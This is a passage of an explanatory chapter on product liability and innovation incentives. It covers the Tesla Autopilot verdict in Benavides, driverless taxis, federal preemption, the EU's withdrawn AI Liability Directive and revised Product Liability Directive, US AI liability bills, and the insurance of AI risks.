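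The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same recording about who should have acted on what the car detected. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the spot where the couple stood. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

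The two sides also failed to agree on a price. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million and that Tesla had refused. Leaving legal costs aside, the offer was worth accepting only if Tesla put its chance of a verdict this large at about 25% or more. Tesla had won both of its earlier trials over alleged design flaws, so it may well have thought the risk was lower. Angulo and Benavides's sister told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down "a lot of money" and a confidential settlement, partly because they wanted the public to know about the missing data.

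The verdict may influence later settlements more than the recording influenced this one, because it gives both sides an example of what a jury might award. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer said he would ask the jury for more than a billion dollars in his next Autopilot case, which concerned the death of a 15-year-old boy in California. Tesla settled that case in September 2025, before trial.

A judge in another Florida case treated Tesla more severely. Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for ‘willful’ and ‘deliberate’ violations in fatal crash lawsuit* covers a 2021 crash that the victims' families blame on a defect or a faulty repair. In October 2025 Judge Michael Robinson found that Tesla had wilfully disregarded orders to hand over test records. It had produced more than 123,000 pages four days before a hearing, with the file names removed. (Electrek's later article on the *Benavides* appeal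 wrongly attributes this finding to Judge Bloom.)

These cases strengthen the argument for requiring companies to share crash data as well as record it. The hacker in *Benavides* said that Tesla has since tightened access to its cars' data and that he could not extract the recording if the same accident happened today.

### Does the verdict deter innovation?

In July 2026 the Chamber, together with associations of insurers and internet companies and a group that lobbies for limits on lawsuits, told the appeals court that the verdict would act as an "innovation tax". The Washington Legal Foundation and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia made similar arguments. The Chamber mainly argues that Tesla might have been safer from lawsuits if it had offered no driver assistance at all, because the plaintiffs claim that Tesla needed the three features because it offered Autopilot,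 not that every car needs them. The Chamber also warns that juries will judge an old design by later technology, and that some safety features carry their own risks. For example, a car that brakes for obstacles outside its lane may sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it.

The plaintiffs answered that Autopilot made drivers more careless and that its name misled people. Their lawyer Adam Boumel said Tesla had put the system on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe". On this view, the verdict punishes Tesla for selling driver assistance without adequate safeguards, and any carmaker can avoid the same result by including them.

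The chapter's model supports part of each argument. Suppose a company already sells driver assistance and is considering a camera that would cut the probability of injury from 0.05 to 0.02. If an injury costs the company 1, the camera saves it 0.03 in expected liability, and its research effort x* rises by the same amount. Without liability, the company would depend on buyers paying for a device that many may find annoying.

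Suppose a company that sells ordinary cars is considering whether to develop driver assistance, and that this is the safer technology from the earlier table, which raises profit from 0.3 to 0.5 and halves the probability of injury from 0.1 to 0.05. If the company paid 1 for every injury in either kind of car, x* would be 0.25. But when a distracted driver crashes an ordinary car, the driver is liable and the company usually pays nothing. If the company pays only for injuries in cars with driver assistance, x* is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, compared with 0.2 under no liability. The company then has less reason to develop a technology that would halve the number of injuries than it would if it were never liable.

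Whether this is a fault in the law depends on what McGee would have done in an ordinary car. If he would have bent down for his phone anyway, Autopilot did not cause the crash, and making Tesla pay discourages a useful product. If he looked away because he trusted Autopilot, the crash was one of the harms of the technology, and Tesla should take it into account. The Washington Legal Foundation objects that the same reasoning could apply to seat belts and airbags, which might also make drivers less careful. But neither takes over any of the driving, so the temptation to stop paying attention is much weaker. The foundation also cites evidence that cars with driver assistance have fewer crashes. Driver assistance includes emergency braking, however, so the figures do not show that a system that steers for the driver makes people safer.

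Tesla is unlikely to give up driver assistance. Elon Musk has described Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, as the difference between the company "being worth a lot of money and being worth basically zero". In the model, liability rarely stops a project with so much profit at stake. Liability is a bigger threat to a smaller carmaker for which driver assistance is a minor selling point. Neither the Chamber nor the foundation names a company that has withdrawn or delayed a safety feature because of the verdict.

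### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has no driver to share the blame, and often the same company develops the system and operates the cars. Galasso and Luo's expectation that liability will move to makers should therefore hold most clearly here. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise settled with her for a reported $8 million to $12 million. The driver who first hit her had fled, so Cruise paid for an accident that it had not started, although its car had made her injuries worse.

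Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 aims to spare victims the argument over who was responsible. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was liable, including the manufacturer.

### Federal standards and the right to sue

The Chamber argues that engineers and safety regulators, rather than juries, should oversee design choices. Galasso and Luo consider a version of this idea in which a federal agency sets safety standards and products that meet them are exempt from some lawsuits under state law, because federal law overrides it (preemption). Companies would know in advance what the law required, and such certainty generally encourages them to invest in research. A single set of rules would also make testing easier. In September 2017, fewer than half of the states explicitly allowed any testing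 of autonomous vehicles, and they disagreed about whether a car needed a steering wheel.

The disadvantage is a loss of flexibility. When a technology is new, regulators may not know enough to set good standards, and standards that are hard to change could steer research in the wrong direction. In the model, preemption could also remove the incentive to favor safer technology. If meeting the standard reduced H to zero, the company would put the same effort, 0.2, into each of the two technologies in the earlier table, which are equally profitable before liability. With H at 1, it puts 0.25 into the safer one and nothing into the riskier one. Under full preemption, the standard itself would have to rule out the riskier product.

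How much certainty companies gain depends on how clearly Congress writes the law. *Riegel v. Medtronic* protected device makers because the law on medical devices expressly overrides state requirements. The law on drugs has no equivalent clause, and a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed a Vermont musician who had lost part of her arm after an injection to sue over the drug's FDA-approved warning label.

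Congress has long preserved the right to sue carmakers. Federal law prevents states from setting their own vehicle safety standards where a federal one covers the same matter, but a company that meets the federal standard can still be liable under common law, the law that judges develop through cases. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), however, the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag because the regulator had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the lawsuit would have taken that choice away.

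Galasso and Luo give the SELF DRIVE Act as an example of the system they describe. The House of Representatives passed it with support from both parties in September 2017, but the Senate never did. The comparison with the FDA is loose, because the bill would have overridden state rules on how automated vehicles are built and perform without giving their makers the protection that medical device makers have under *Riegel*. The 2026 version would also override state vehicle rules but keep common-law suits. Companies would have one set of rules for building and testing cars, but they would still risk a verdict like the one in *Benavides*, which would give them a reason to make cars safer than the standard requires.

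A Senate bill from August 2026, S. 5336, would go much further and bar lawsuits that blame a company for failing to exceed federal standards. If such a rule had covered driver assistance in 2019, it could have defeated most of the design claim against Tesla, because no federal standard required geofencing, a driver-facing camera or braking for obstacles outside the lane. The rule would remove the penalty for offering driver assistance that the Chamber complains about, but also much of the legal incentive to add safeguards before regulators require them, when a new technology is likely to need them most.

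## Developers, suppliers and insurers: EU and US proposals for AI

AI products often combine parts from several companies. A small firm may sell hospitals a triage assistant that runs another company's general-purpose model on a third company's chips. Galasso and Luo argue that the supplier of a part with many uses can face liability far above what it earns from any one use, as DuPont did with jaw implants. That liability may hurt its customers' research and may justify an exemption like the one Congress gave suppliers of implant materials in 1998. Galasso and Luo leave open when lawmakers should grant one.

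The usual legal protection for component suppliers may be weaker for AI developers than it was for DuPont, whose polymer was sound as a raw material. A language model that gives a nurse dangerous advice is arguably defective itself. Many developers also help customers adapt their models, so an exemption limited to suppliers that take no part in design would not cover them. Galasso and Luo add that such a limit may discourage suppliers from merging with the companies they supply. It may also encourage modular products, in which liability for each part is easier to separate.

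Large firms attract more lawsuits because they can pay, but they can also bear losses better and promise to cover their suppliers' liability. Small firms depend more on insurance, which Galasso and Luo expect to be scarce while insurers have little data on AI accidents. Even in a developed insurance market, high premiums could keep small firms out.

Bankruptcy has the opposite effect. Suppose an injury costs 1 but a small firm owns only 0.4, so that H, its expected cost per injury, cannot exceed 0.4. With the riskier technology from the earlier table, a large firm that must pay in full does no research, while the small firm's x* is 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.12. The small firm's victims recover less than half of their losses and have a reason to sue its suppliers, as Vitek's patients did. Compulsory insurance would correct this only if insurers will sell it.

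### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed a milder measure, the AI Liability Directive. Victims would still have had to prove fault under national law, but courts would have helped them do so. According to the European Parliament's page tracking the proposal, *AI liability directive*, the Commission wanted to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies.

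Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants. A well-qualified woman is rejected, suspects that the program marks women down, and wants to sue its developer. The EU's AI Act, which sets safety rules for AI, classes recruitment software as high-risk. Her case would have gone as follows:

1. She asks the developer for its records of training data and tests. If it refuses, she can ask a court to order disclosure, provided she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court limits the order to what she needs and protects trade secrets.
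2. If the developer ignores the order, the court presumes that it broke a relevant duty. If it complies, she has to find the breach in the records, for example that nobody checked the training data for bias.
3. She proves that the program's low score cost her the job.
4. If the breach is reasonably likely to have influenced the score, the court presumes that it did. The developer can rebut this, for instance by showing that men with the same qualifications scored equally badly.

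The claimant would then have received compensation only if national law recognised her kind of loss. For AI outside the high-risk category, the directive would have given claimants no right to disclosure, and courts would have presumed the causal link only where proving it was excessively difficult.

Disclosure was probably the most valuable part of the directive for someone in her position. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to find out whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to say could count as evidence of discrimination. EU equality law already shifts part of the burden of proof to employers, so the directive would have made the most difference in a claim against the developer.

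Because the directive covered only AI, its effect on innovation depends on how easily people could already sue over the older technology. Suppose an injury from the older technology costs its maker 1, but an injury from AI costs only 0.5 because AI is so opaque that many victims cannot prove their case. The table applies the chapter's formula with separate values for the two technologies.

| New AI technology | x* when an AI injury costs 0.5 | x* when it costs 1 |
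|---|---|---|
| Safer than the old | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| Riskier than the old | 0.15 | 0 |

Making it easier for victims to prove their claims reduces research on both technologies, but much more on the riskier one, which was profitable only because its victims could not sue successfully. If AI cases were already as easy to win as others, extra help for victims would put AI at a disadvantage even when it is safer.

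### The withdrawal

Parliament suspended work on the directive until the EU had adopted the AI Act, and the Commission sent an updated text in July 2024. In September 2024, a study by Parliament's research service recommended a broader law that would cover general-purpose AI and other software, combine fault-based and strict liability, and take the form of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. At a committee debate that December, members disagreed about whether the EU needed common rules.

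On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The legal affairs committee had still planned to vote in January 2026, but in May 2025 the internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked for its rejection. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

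Industry groups argued that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already gave companies enough new law to absorb, and that nobody yet knew what gaps the two would leave. Axel Voss, the German MEP responsible for the proposed AI Liability Directive, said that withdrawing it would benefit large technology companies and leave smaller ones facing 27 different national systems. Consumer groups also objected to the withdrawal, although BEUC, their European federation, had criticised the proposal for still making victims prove fault.

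Voss's argument about national differences supported the regulation that the research service recommended more strongly than it supported the directive. The directive would have given victims the same minimum help in every country, but each country would still have defined fault and compensable harm, and could have given victims more help. The gaps left by the directive's withdrawal have become more pressing since AI agents began causing harm during testing, before they were on sale. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed another member of Parliament, Brando Benifei, about the gaps and the case for a new European law.

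### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU did adopt the other half of the 2022 package, the revised Product Liability Directive, in October 2024. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 directive it replaces still applies to earlier products.

The new directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI, whether they sell it on a disc, inside a machine or as an online service. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. A company can be liable for defects that appear after the sale if they come from its updates, missing security updates, or what the system learned while the company controlled it.

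Strict liability here still requires the victim to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. As in the withdrawn proposal, a victim with a plausible claim can obtain evidence from the company, and a court presumes a defect if the company does not hand it over. A court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

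Under the directive, if a household robot injures its owner because of a fault in the AI model that controls it, the owner can sue the robot's maker, the model's developer, or both. The developer is not liable if the fault lay in the robot's design or in the maker's instructions to the developer. This resembles the American rule on components, and it gives suppliers such as DuPont no more protection from being sued than that rule does. If a small software company supplies a defective component, the manufacturer can agree by contract not to recover the damages from it, but victims can still sue the company directly.

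Compensation is available for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. It is not available for purely financial loss, discrimination, breaches of privacy or damage to property used only for work. The rejected job applicant would therefore receive no compensation, nor would a customer whose AI agent makes a bad purchase. JPMorgan, for example, leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

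In the chapter's model, the directive should favour safer software over riskier software, since it raises the cost of an injury for makers of old and new programs alike. This applies only to the harms the directive covers, so the maker of a medical chatbot has a reason to prevent dangerous advice, but the maker of recruitment software has no new reason to prevent bias. Companies can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes that defence. The defence spares makers of the most novel products some of the uncertainty that Porter complained about, but it leaves the victims of those products without compensation.

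### The US bills

US courts apply ordinary state tort law to AI, and the Trump administration prefers to keep it that way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents settle who pays for harm caused by an AI agent, or how careful its developer has to be. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argued in a statement to Congress that existing law will work well in some respects but may punish the wrong companies in others, and that courts, which decide one case at a time, may adapt slowly.

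The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue over AI products. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable care in designing a system or warning about its risks, or if they sold it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Companies that use the system would be liable if they substantially changed it or deliberately misused it. Developers could not avoid liability through their terms of service, and states could pass stronger laws.

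The bill's findings, as reproduced by congress.wiki, state that product liability would give developers the certainty to keep innovating. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that it would set American AI back. The model supports neither claim in full. A general rise in liability would move research from riskier systems to safer ones. The reasonable-care standard would also weaken this effect above the legal minimum, because a developer that has taken reasonable care saves little by doing more. The separate rule on unreasonably dangerous products would restore some of the incentive to exceed that minimum.

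Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the opposite approach in June 2025. Her RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over errors made when doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals use AI in their work. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to combine such protection with a transparency requirement. To qualify, developers would have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour and information about its training, testing and limitations, and keep both up to date. Developers that were reckless or committed fraud would lose the protection. Professionals would remain liable for malpractice.

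Whether this would change which products firms develop depends on how much professionals know about the risks. Suppose a doctor rather than the developer pays 1 for each injury. A doctor who knows the risks will pay 0.1 less for the old tool, which injures one patient in ten, but only 0.05 less for the safer one. The developer's research effort on the safer tool is then (0.5 − 0.05) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.25, the same as if the developer were liable, and its effort on the riskier tool is still zero. If doctors cannot tell the tools apart, effort is 0.2 on both. The disclosure that Lummis demands in exchange for protection could therefore make the protection harmless, provided that busy doctors read it and it describes the risks accurately. Galasso and Luo's malpractice study suggests that doctors who fear lawsuits buy protective equipment, though the risks of that equipment may be easier to judge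 than those of an AI model.

Congress has passed neither bill, and the proposals of autumn 2026 focus on AI agents that harm outsiders. In October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of agents liable for hacking, with criminal and civil penalties, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Hawley's position puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). An earlier draft by Senate negotiators combined a duty of care for AI companies with a ban on state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate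 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of these proposals. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also set safety standards and let the government block a dangerous model. Companies that met the federal standards would still have to follow state rules. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy is its only Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

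Liability to third parties should affect safety more than liability to customers, because a stranger whose computer an AI agent breaks into cannot influence the agent's price, just as a pedestrian cannot influence a robot's. The word "unintended" also matters, because a rule that covers every unintended action, whether or not the developer was careless, would reward developers for any improvement in control over their models, including improvements that no court would have thought to require.

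| Bill | Who pays | For what | Research on safer products | Research on riskier products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | Careless design or warnings, and unreasonably dangerous products | Rises | Falls |
| RISE Act | Professionals who use AI, if the developer discloses enough | Malpractice | Unchanged if professionals know the risks, otherwise falls | Unchanged if professionals know the risks, otherwise rises |
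| SAFE AI Act draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Unintended actions against third parties | Rises | Falls |

The predictions for each bill are relative to a system in which developers already pay for some of the harm. They are also based on the assumption that a new model and the one it replaces face the same rules. If a law covered only the most advanced models, a developer could reduce its liability by keeping its model just below the threshold, even if a more advanced one would be safer.

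### Do insurers cover AI harm?

Most businesses have a general liability policy, which insures them against injuries to others. Older policies seldom mention AI, so they may cover harm from it by default. Insurers have begun to change this. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies with AI exclusions. Berkley's wording would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Because insurers can choose whether to add such clauses, we can't tell from their existence how many customers have lost cover.

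Other insurers have started to sell policies designed for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the policy could cover the resulting claims, but it would not pay for every mistake if accuracy stayed at 95%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded around the same time, audits AI agents against its own safety standard before insuring them. Such policies help small firms enter the market and, if the premium depends on the test results, give them a reason to make their products safer.

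Galasso and Luo attributed the likely shortage of insurance to a lack of data, which should ease over time. Insurers now worry at least as much about many customers suffering the same failure at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of a claim each year. If their risks are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and set its premiums accordingly. If they all use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer may have no claims for decades and then 10,000 in a single year. The average number of claims per year is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second case. More data on past accidents would not solve this problem, which is greatest for the companies that supply general-purpose models.

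Large developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. These claims were mostly about copyright rather than injuries. Galasso and Luo expected large firms to self-insure by setting money aside like this, but a start-up that builds on those companies' models could not do the same.
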